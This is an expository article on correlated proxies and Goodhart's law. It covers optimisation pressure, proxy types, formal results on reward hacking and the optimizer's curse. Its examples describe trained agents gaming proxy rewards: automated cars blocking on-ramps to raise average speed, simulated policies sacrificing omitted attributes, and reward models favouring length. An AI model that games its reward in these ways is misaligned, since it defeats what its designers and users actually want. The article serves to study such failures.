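# Correlated proxies: optimising a variable that tracks the target, and when the correlation breaks

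## Target, proxy and correlation: the terms needed

A correlated proxy is a quantity that people measure and try to increase in place of something they value, because the two have moved together in the past. Such proxies are used in monetary policy, in pay schemes, in medical trials that track a blood marker instead of survival, and in AI systems trained on a numerical score. The correlation is often real, but it can break when someone pushes the proxy so hard that the conditions that produced the correlation no longer hold.

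Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied such a case on a simulated highway, where a few automated cars help regulate a larger stream of human drivers. The designer wants short journeys, so the true objective is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. The designer might instead reward average speed, a sensible stand-in because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. But software trained to maximise average speed raised it by using the automated cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely, and commutes were far worse than under ordinary driving.

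The target, V, is the quantity the designer wants more of, here short commutes. The proxy, U, is the quantity the designer measures and optimises instead, here average speed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, these are usually called the true reward and the proxy reward. The reference distribution is the population of cases in which the correlation was observed, here ordinary human driving. For an agent, the reference policy is the way of acting that generates those cases (Laidlaw and colleagues call it the base policy).

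### The correlation coefficient

To compute the correlation between U and V, take each case in the reference distribution, express its proxy value and its target value as a number of standard deviations above or below their averages, multiply the two numbers, and average the products over all cases:

r = E[ ((U − μ_U) / σ_U) × ((V − μ_V) / σ_V) ]

E stands for the average over the reference distribution, μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when above-average proxy values tend to accompany above-average target values, and it equals 1 only when the cases fall on a rising straight line. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that r be greater than zero for the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They chose this weak requirement because designers rarely know more than that about their proxies.

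The coefficient r describes one distribution, so it can change if you reweight the cases or add new ones. It also doesn't show what causes what. Swapping U and V in the formula doesn't change r, so a high r between speed and short commutes is equally compatible with speed shortening commutes and with light demand producing both.

The third omission matters most for what follows. Because r is an average, cases that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to it, however badly the proxy and the target disagree in them. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so blocked ramps barely affect it. In an invented population, the proxy and the target are equal in 999 of every 1,000 cases, taking the values +1 and −1 with equal frequency. In the remaining case, the proxy is +3 and the target is −3. The correlation is 0.98, which most empirical researchers would welcome, yet the case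 with the highest proxy value has the lowest target value.

### Selection, intervention and optimisation pressure

Someone can get a higher proxy value by selection, which means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value, or by intervention, which means acting on the world to change that value. A planner who picks the days with the highest average speed from old traffic records is selecting, and will mostly find days with short commutes. Sending cars to block the ramps in order to raise the average speed is intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model selection as a regulator admitting only the states of the world in which the metric exceeds a threshold. Intervention, unlike selection, can alter the relationship between the proxy and the target. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills,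 and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind. Training a driving program involves both selection and intervention, because the training process selects among policies and each policy intervenes on the traffic.

In either case, the amount of optimisation pressure matters. Optimisation pressure is how far optimisation moves the distribution of outcomes away from the reference distribution. Its simplest measure is n, the number of cases drawn at random when only the one with the highest proxy value is kept. Applied to the invented population above, with ties broken at random, this procedure gives these averages.

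| Cases drawn (n) | Average proxy value of the case kept | Average target value of the case kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | −1.53 |

Nobody has intervened here, and the correlation in the population is 0.98 throughout. A sample of 10 will very probably miss the deviant case, so the best of 10 is nearly always a good one. A sample of 1,000 contains the deviant case about 63% of the time, and the procedure then always picks it. The outcome depends on how proxy and target are distributed as well as on the count n. The same 1,000 draws would do no damage in a population where the two jointly follow a bell curve with a positive correlation.

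A count of draws is of little use for a trained agent, because the agent does not draw cases from a list. The alternative is to measure how far optimisation moves the distribution of outcomes. Two measures are common in the literature. The KL divergence takes the ratio of each outcome's probability after optimisation to its probability before, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the distribution after optimisation. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the same distribution and subtracts one.

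The logarithm makes a large practical difference. When n is 1,000, the probability of the deviant case rises from 0.1% to about 63%, a factor of roughly 630. This factor enters KL divergence as its logarithm, 6.4, but enters chi-squared divergence as 630, so a chi-squared penalty is far larger for reaching outcomes that were rare in the reference. The same gap appears in best-of-n selection generally. If no two cases tie on the proxy, keeping the best of n gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. The chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 4.3 for 10 draws and 499 for 1,000.

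### Goodhart's law and four mechanisms

The best-known claim about optimising proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money stock, which was easier to manage. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the authorities had chosen as targets.

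The British authorities changed their whole approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, described running the new system as troublesome. A Bank of England article of the period, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found that including the interest rate on certificates of deposit in its equations made it easier to explain how M3, a broad measure of money, had behaved since 1971. But it warned that the figures for 1972 and 1973 might be a poor guide to the future.

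At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. *Goodhart's law* describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. In *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, Goodhart (2007) said that people credited him "without much justification" with having undermined monetarism. Luck also partly explains the collapse he observed. An aggregate chosen because it fit past data best probably owes some of that fit to chance, and would have fit later data somewhat less well even if no central bank had targeted it.

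Goodhart's law, as he worded it, concerns an observed regularity, meaning a correlation over some reference distribution. It does not cover measures that capture part of the target directly. This scope is easy to miss in Marilyn Strathern's popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that these regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

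Pressure on a proxy often destroys its correlation with the target, but not always. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a linear prediction model to honest data and publishes it. A new group of people then alter their inputs, at a cost, to get better predictions. If an input has weight β in the model and altering it by an amount a costs ca²/2, each person shifts that input by β/c, so people manipulate heavily weighted inputs the most. This raises everyone's prediction by the same amount, β²/c for each input. The predictions are therefore too high, but they rank people exactly as they would have without manipulation, and the statistician can correct them by lowering the model's intercept. If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, the statistician has to correct the slopes.

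Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, separated four mechanisms that usually go under the one name. As Manheim and Garrabrant define them:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error in the proxy, so the target comes out lower than the proxy would indicate.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a region where the old relationship does not hold, as when someone extrapolates the relation between height and wind speed past the top of the atmospheric boundary layer.
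- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises marks by rewriting them.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The four often occur together. The blocked ramps are extremal, since ordinary driving almost never produces them. They are also causal, because the automated cars raised average speed in a way that did not shorten commutes.

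### Shortfall, null gain and harm

Writers who report that a proxy "failed" can mean different things. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* counts it as a failure when the target changes less than past statistics led the optimiser to expect. Manheim and Garrabrant describe optimisation that has become "ineffective or harmful", which covers two separate conditions. Three outcomes need separate names, and each is measured from the target's level before optimisation began.

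A shortfall means that the target rises, but by less than the reader expected from the proxy's gain. A reader who expects a gain of two standard deviations in the proxy to bring a gain of two in the target will see a shortfall whenever r is below 1. If the relationship is linear, multiplying the proxy's gain by r corrects for this, and the target will then fall short only if the relationship has changed. A null gain means that the proxy has risen but the target is at its starting level. Harm means that the target has fallen below that level. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term reward hacking only for harm, when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, because the designer might then do better to keep the reference policy.

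All three occur in the invented population. With 10 draws, the target falls slightly short, reaching 0.96 instead of 1.02. With 100, it falls far short. Near 290 draws the gain disappears, and at 1,000 the target is well below its starting value of zero.

In the row for 100 draws, the target has fallen from its peak of about 0.96 to 0.62. The last 90 draws made the result worse, but they did not cause harm overall, because the optimiser is still much better off than someone who took a case at random. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The extra training can weaken the link between two tests and make further effort counterproductive without leaving the pupils worse off than if the teacher had done nothing. A graph on which the target turns downwards therefore shows that the optimiser went too far, but it establishes harm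 only if it also shows the target falling below its starting level. Harm can also occur without a peak, because an intervention that raises the proxy at the target's expense can lower the target from the first step.

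## Three kinds of proxy: correlates, subsets and approximate sums

Whether optimisation ends in a shortfall, a null gain or harm depends partly on what the proxy has in common with the target. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes a state of the world by n numerical features, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty there is. The target V is a function of all n features. Neth distinguishes three kinds of stand-in for it:

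- A subset proxy is a function of only k of the n features, where k is smaller than n. A person who cares about health in general but counts only steps is using one.
- A proxy with a simpler functional form uses all the features but combines them more crudely. If V is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, a designer might settle for x + y. The usual case, with the right features and the wrong weights, is a weighted-sum proxy.
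- A correlated proxy uses different features altogether. The designer cares only about x but measures y, in the belief that x and y are correlated.

Neth concentrates on subset proxies, because people often resort to proxies when some features are hard to measure.

This list mixes two ways of classifying proxies. "Subset" and "weighted-sum" describe how the proxy's formula relates to the target's formula, while "correlated" describes how the two quantities behave over some population of cases, whatever their formulas. Neth adds the requirement that a correlate share no features with the target. Laidlaw and colleagues do not require this, so on their definition one proxy can be both a subset and a correlate. What the designer knows also matters. A designer who has both formulas can see that the proxy is part of the target, but one who has only past records of the two quantities has established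 only a correlation.

### One target and four proxies

Suppose a school values its pupils' reading, x, three times as much as their arithmetic, y, so that V = 3x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep x² + y² at or below 1. The highest possible V is 3.16, with x at 0.95 and y at 0.32. The standard of the school's buildings, z, contributes nothing to V but draws on the same budget, so including it changes the limit to x² + y² + z² ≤ 1. In past records z rose with x and y, because well-funded schools had more of all three.

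| Proxy maximised | Relation to the formula 3x + y | Where the school ends | V there | Share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | right features, wrong weights | x = y = 0.71 | 2.83 | 89% |
| x | subset | x = 1 | 3.00 | 95% |
| y | subset | y = 1 | 1.00 | 32% |
| z | no shared feature | z = 1 | 0.00 | 0% |

The subset proxy x does better than x + y, even though x + y includes every feature that V depends on. This is because x omits a feature that matters little, while x + y undervalues the one that matters most. A school that starts with x and y both at 0.3 has a V of 1.2. Maximising y then lowers V to 1, and maximising z lowers it further.

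The school would not have seen the problem in past correlations. Suppose the records come from schools that differ only in funding and divide it equally, so that x = y = z in every one. All four proxies then have a correlation of exactly 1 with V, although maximising them gives between 0% and 95% of the best value, depending on the proxy. Suppose instead that the records come from schools that spend their whole budget on reading and arithmetic, and that these schools are spread evenly along the quarter circle x² + y² = 1. The correlation with V is then 0.98 for x, 0.38 for x + y and −0.83 for y. Arithmetic is a subset proxy in both sets of records because its formula has not changed, but it is a correlate only in the first.

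### What happens to omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about the attributes that a subset proxy omits. In their model, a human's utility depends on L attributes of the world and is continuous and strictly increasing in each. A robot receives a proxy that is strictly increasing in some of these attributes and ignores the rest. The model represents limited resources with a cost function that is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost is at most zero. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the proxy's highest feasible value. If this process converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

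To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its floor in the final state. The robot can lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which frees resources to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy does count. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so the old state cannot have been the maximum. In the school, an optimiser of y can keep cutting reading and using the freed resources for arithmetic until no reading remains.

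The exchange does not depend on the human's utility function, so Neth extends the theorem to correlates. If V is x and the proxy is y, maximising y still drives x to its minimum. A full treatment would add a probability distribution to represent the past correlation, but the exchange already suggests why optimisation breaks such correlations. The extension requires the proxy to compete with the target for resources. If better buildings cost nothing, the cost function no longer rises with z, so the theorem does not apply. The school could then raise z as far as it liked while V stayed at 1.2.

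An omitted attribute at its floor may not be a bad outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say as much, and they prove a second theorem about when it is. Optimising any subset proxy pushes utility below whatever level one cares to name, provided two conditions hold:

- The states that are affordable and worth at least that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or undesirable.
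- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

The compactness condition is also necessary for so general a guarantee.

The outcome depends heavily on how low the features can go, as an example from Neth shows. V is x + y, the proxy is x, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. V is highest, at 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximising x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so V is 4.25. This is harm if the world began at (3, 3), where V is 6, but a gain if it began at (2, 2), where V is 4. If y can instead fall to −10, the optimiser gives up ten more units of y to gain another 0.07 of x, and V ends near −5.7.

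Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If an S-shaped function squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1, the condition fails, yet maximising x still leads to the same state. Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best feasible state has some omitted feature above its floor, and it guarantees that full optimisation of the proxy misses the best state. Actual Balance is stronger and guarantees that full optimisation causes harm. It holds when some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state.

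The school's best state includes both reading and arithmetic, so Minimal Balance holds whether the proxy is x or y. Actual Balance holds only for y, because a school without reading is worth at most 1, less than the 1.2 it began with, while a school without arithmetic can be worth 3. Applying the stronger condition therefore requires judging how much the omitted features are worth, which is hard when nobody can measure them. Both conditions describe the end of optimisation, but they don't specify how soon it arrives. Whether they support predictions of catastrophe is a separate argument.

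Optimising a subset proxy may raise V considerably before lowering it. If the school uses its unspent resources first, raising y alone lifts V from 1.2 to 1.85. After that, arithmetic has to displace reading, and V falls to 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated recommendation system with four attributes, namely advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system started with high diversity and well-being, and the proxy covered only revenue and engagement. Utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting level, and the same happened for every other pair of attributes. Whether utility ends below its starting level depends on where the system starts. If each attribute has a floor of zero, optimising a proxy that simply adds two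 attributes ends with each of them at 7.07. Total utility is then 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20, so a system that began below 14.1 would have ended with higher utility than it started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable subset proxy is then an equal gain in utility. The school could raise arithmetic with reading held at 0.3, and V would rise to 1.85 and stay there. For a proxy that shares nothing with the target, the same restriction prevents harm but produces no gain, because the proxy contains nothing of value that could increase. If the school holds reading and arithmetic constant while it improves its buildings, V stays at 1.2.

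In practice an omitted quality need not fall all the way to its floor. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, and its evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour follows the evaluation to a degree λ and the designer's real objective to a degree 1 − λ. A quality with true weight w and reward weight r then has the effective weight

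- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it,
- (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Wang and Huang prove that an uncovered quality never gets more effort than would be best for the designer. It gets strictly less if effort is equally productive across qualities and every quality gets some. As long as λ is below 1, the uncovered quality keeps some weight and may keep some effort. At λ = 1 its weight is zero and its effort falls to its minimum, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. That theorem therefore describes an optimiser that pursues only the proxy. A system that has acquired part of the designer's objective in some other way would neglect uncovered qualities less severely.

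### The cost of wrong weights

Wang and Huang can treat omission and misweighting in one model because a feature omitted from a sum is a feature with a weight of zero. In the school, optimising the proxy achieves a share of the best value equal to the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the proxy's weights. When the true weights are (3, 1), proxy weights of (1, 1) give 89%, (1, 0) give 95%, and (0, 1) give 32%. Small errors in the weights lose very little value. A proxy of 2.7x + 1.1y, with each weight 10% off in opposite directions, keeps 99.8% of the best value.

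Effort depends on relative weights, which creates a difficulty for Wang and Huang's further claim that a covered quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. If two qualities are equally valuable and equally productive, but one is rewarded at half its worth and the other not at all, the rewarded quality still has the larger effective weight. It therefore gets more than half the effort, which is more than the designer would want.

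A household's shopping gives an estimate of the average loss when someone misjudges many weights at once. The household buys k goods, and its utility is the sum of c_j × ln(x_j), where x_j is the amount of good j and c_j is how much the household values it. It does best to spend on each good in proportion to c_j. A buyer who has only estimates ĉ_j will spend in proportion to those instead. Write C and Ĉ for the sums of the true and estimated weights. The utility lost is

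L = C × Σ (c_j/C) × ln[ (c_j/C) / (ĉ_j/Ĉ) ]

Apart from the factor C, this is the KL divergence between the right division of the budget and the one the buyer chooses.

To average over many households, suppose the logarithm of each true weight follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation η. Suppose also that each estimate is wrong by an independent factor, whose logarithm follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The expected loss is then approximately

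E(L) ≈ k × (σ²/2) × e^(η²/2)

The average of C is k × e^(η²/2), so the buyer loses about σ²/2 for each unit of total weight. The household would lose the same amount if its budget were multiplied by e^(−σ²/2). When σ is 0.1, estimates are typically about 10% off, and the loss is equivalent to cutting the budget by half a percent. When σ is 1, estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.7, and the equivalent cut is 39%, although the approximation is less reliable for errors this large.

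Even then, it can be worth optimising the estimates fully. In a simulation, 1,000 randomly chosen ways of dividing the budget were ranked from lowest to highest estimated utility. When σ was 1, average true utility rose all the way to the top of the ranking. When σ was 3, where a typical error is a factor of 20, it rose until about the 950th place and fell sharply over the last 50. So whether heavy optimisation of a weighted-sum proxy backfires can depend on the size of the errors as well as their presence.

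Omitting a feature causes a much larger loss in the shopping model than in the school model. As the estimate for one good approaches zero, the buyer spends almost nothing on it, and the loss grows without limit because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The school lost 5% by leaving out arithmetic. The losses differ because the household cannot do without any good, while the school can trade all of its arithmetic for reading with a tolerable loss.

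Small errors are not always cheap, either. If target and proxy are both weighted sums, with weights w_i and ŵ_i, the loss from maximising the proxy has an upper limit:

loss ≤ Σ (w_i − ŵ_i) × (s*_i − ŝ_i)

Here s* is the best state and ŝ is the state that maximises the proxy. A small error in a weight is harmless only if the feature that the weight multiplies cannot change much relative to what is at stake.

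*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which this limit does not help. An agent can remain at an instrumental goal, a state that matters because it leads to a terminal goal. The proxy gives a large reward M at the terminal goal, but it also mistakenly gives M/20 at the instrumental one. Once the agent goes for the terminal goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything again. It therefore gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal and repeatedly collecting M/20, so it never pursues the terminal goal. Although the mistaken reward is small compared with M, it is large compared with the average reward the agent could have earned by doing what the designer wanted.

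### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives an exact condition for a proxy that omits or simplifies something to be safe under any amount of optimisation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its return is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and moving to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

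Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, at (1, 1, 1). A proxy of (1, 1, 0), which omits the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. A proxy of (1, 0, 0) is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy with the wrong weights can also be unhackable or hackable. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable if the true values are (1, 1.5, 2) but hackable if they are (1, 1.5, 3), because the kitchen is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together. In this example, a designer can safely omit rooms if their combined value is less than that of each remaining room.

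This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. With the same proxy (1, 1, 0) and true values of (1, 1, 1), a policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both measures. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true values, so the proxy ranks the much worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for every set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning a region in which the action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If two such sums increase in different directions, there is always some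 direction in which one rises and the other falls, and in an open region the optimiser can move that way. Likewise, if the school lowers x by 0.1 and raises y by 0.2, x + y goes up by 0.1 and 3x + y goes down by 0.1.

The result holds for the following sets:

- all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state;
- all non-stationary policies, which may also take the past into account;
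- all policies whose return is within some fixed positive margin of the best;
- all policies that are nearly deterministic, as long as they keep some room for chance.

The result doesn't hold for finite sets of policies. For any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This includes the set of all deterministic policies in a world with finitely many states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues say the result shows that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling, which omits the finite case. Their conclusion that unhackability is too strict a standard for practical use is still reasonable, because most learning algorithms search among stochastic policies.

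Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because one badly ranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would encounter that pair. In the school example, x + y is hackable, but optimising it still achieves 89% of the best value. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for nearly every subset, weighted-sum and correlated proxy, but it doesn't estimate how much value would be lost by optimising any of them.

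### Hard cases

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort proxies differently. A misweighted proxy contains the same considerations as the true reward but gives them different importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses different considerations to capture the same concept. A proxy with a scope error covers only a restricted domain, such as the highways but not the local streets. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards in four simulations and trained agents of increasing size on each. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents got larger.

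| Simulation | Proxy | Error type | Relation between the formulas | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | wrong weights | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | wrong weights | yes |
| Traffic | speed instead of commute time | ontological | different quantity | yes |
| Traffic | speed near the merge only | scope | different quantity, on part of the road | yes |
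| Pandemic | penalises health costs too little | misweighting | wrong weights | no |
| Pandemic | ignores political cost | ontological | subset | yes |
| Atari game Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | wrong weights | no |
| Atari game Riverraid | survival with little shooting, instead of score | ontological | different quantity | no |
| Blood glucose | health risk instead of cost of treatment | ontological | roughly a subset | yes |

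Misweighting did damage in one of four cases, and the other errors did damage in four of five. This fits the idea that wrong weights are usually the milder fault, but nine hand-made rewards are a small sample, and the table covers only the effect of larger models. When Pan and colleagues instead trained an agent for longer on the Riverraid reward that underweights smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

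The two classifications disagree on the pandemic reward. The true reward counts health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy omits political cost. Pan and colleagues class this as an ontological error, but by formula the proxy is a subset. The larger model imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which raises the political cost. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, the model sacrificed the omitted attribute, here political goodwill, to improve the ones the proxy included. The glucose reward is similar. The true reward is the patient's expected spending on insulin and hospital visits, but the proxy measures health risk, which captures only the hospital visits. Larger models reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that the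 treatment became more expensive overall.

Speed as a proxy for commute time is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are "speed" and "commute time", the proxy and the target share no features, and speed is a correlate in Neth's narrow sense. But a car's travel time over a fixed distance is the distance divided by its speed. If the features are the speeds of the individual cars, average speed uses the same features as total commute time but combines them wrongly, adding the speeds instead of their inverses. If ten cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and one stops while the other nine speed up to 25, the average speed rises to 22.5 even though one driver never arrives. The classification of scope errors also depends on how the features are described. A city that monitors congestion only on its highways is using a subset proxy if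 each road counts as a separate feature.

Speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary human driving, but not under every policy. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation from 30 runs of policies they had trained, some taken from the first 1% of training and some from the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was negative for speed at the highway merge, the only negative value among the four environments they tested. This value is not strictly comparable with the positive one for human driving, because Laidlaw and colleagues correlated single moments of driving, while Pan and colleagues correlated whole runs. In most of the other cases, the correlation remained strongly positive even where the true reward had fallen.

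A learned reward model is the hardest case, because nobody can write down either formula. Developers train such a model on human judgements of a system's outputs and then optimise the system for the model's score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the score as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable the output really is, α lies between 0 and 1, and s is a spurious feature that earned reward in the training data but has no intrinsic connection to acceptability. This is a weighted sum, but its fault lies in something added to the target. It includes the target and a correlate of the target at once. The length of an answer could play the part of s: Wang and Huang note that evaluation scores often rise with length even when the designer would prefer a concise answer. The 2026 paper gives an example in which optimising such a score lowers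 the true rate of acceptable outputs, although the score had looked predictive in training.

If developers knew α and s, they could subtract the spurious part. In practice they can check only whether the score agrees with human judgement on outputs like those in the training data. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a reward model which generalises well to such outputs should correlate with the true reward on them. Nobody has established any other link between the learned reward and the true one, so a learned reward model is a correlated proxy, even if its unknown formula contains most of the target.

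## Selecting high scorers when the proxy contains random error

A reward model that agrees with human judges on average will still score some poor answers too high and some good ones too low. The simplest way to represent this is to write the proxy U as the target V plus an error X, so that U = V + X. We assume for now that X averages zero and is independent of V. An optimiser then keeps the cases with the highest U. Since nobody acts on the world or games the score, the main remaining danger is Garrabrant's regressional mechanism, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a favourable error. The damage depends mostly on how common very large errors are.

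### Bell-shaped target and error

Suppose that V and X both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. If you measure proxy and target in standard deviations from their averages, a case's expected target is r times its proxy score:

E[V | U = u] = r × u

With r = 0.8, a case that scores 3 on the proxy has an average target of 2.4. The rule holds at every score, however extreme, so a higher score always means a higher expected target. These are the averages when r is 0.8:

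| Cases kept | Average proxy | Average target | Correlation among the cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| top half | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| top 10% | 1.75 | 1.40 | 0.48 |
| top 1% | 2.67 | 2.13 | 0.38 |
| top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.69 | 0.33 |

The target rises in every row, but by less than the proxy. Multiplying the proxy by 0.8 predicts the target exactly.

The last column falls because selection narrows the spread of the proxy scores but not the spread of the target around its expected value, which stays at 0.6 standard deviations. If selection cuts the variance of the proxy to a fraction d of what it was, the correlation among the selected cases is

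r√d / √(r²d + 1 − r²)

In the top 1%, d is about 0.10. The selected cases have such similar scores that the score explains little of the remaining difference between them. Similarly, when a university admits only applicants with very high test scores, the test predicts grades poorly among the admitted students, even if they are far better than a random draw of applicants. A sharp drop in correlation among the selected cases is therefore not evidence that the selection did harm.

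### Why the top scorer is seldom the best case

Even when selection works well on average, the case with the highest proxy value is usually not the one with the highest target value. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of tennis, where players with faster serves tend to win more, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. A hidden trade-off might explain this, for instance if players who practise the serve too much neglect the rest of their game. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but argues that the pattern is too widespread for them to explain every case.

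Lewis illustrates this with an invented world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 above. Someone at +3 who is at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness will be richer than someone at +4 with average conscientiousness. About 11 of the 500 should be that conscientious, but there is only about a one in five chance that any of the 10 are. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group. On a scatter plot of wealth against intelligence, the points roughly fill a tilted ellipse, whose rightmost point is not its highest.

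A reader who posted simulations under *Why the tails come apart* found that the correlation, r, had to exceed about 0.95 before the top case on one variable was also the top case on the other more than half the time. This threshold depends on the sample size. If the variables are jointly normal and r is below 1, the chance of a match falls towards zero as the population grows, although very slowly when r is high.

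The top scorer is still your best bet. As Lewis points out, some other charity is probably better than the one you rated highest, but you don't know which one.

### The optimizer's curse

The top scorer's rating also tends to overstate its worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average overestimate is 1.54.

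This holds for any unbiased estimates, not only for the bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its estimate overstates its value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. The best option's overstatement averages zero, so the chosen option's must average at least zero.

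The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the choice by 0.54. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The overestimates come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007; the original paper had 0.22 and 0.05.) Errors that all the options share cause less overestimation than independent ones. Suppose two options are equally good, and the analyst is equally likely to rate each one too high or too low by some fixed amount. The chosen option's rating is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they are always the same. In the second case, the decision maker's expectation is right on average.

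Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. With normal distributions, this shrinks each estimate towards the prior average, and shrinks noisier estimates more. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the decision maker makes the same choice but expects less from it.

If some estimates are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which option to choose. Suppose the options' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One option has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 4/4 = 1 and 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the option with the lower estimate is the better choice. Ben-Haim cautions that the decision maker may have no good source for the prior and error distributions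 this correction requires.

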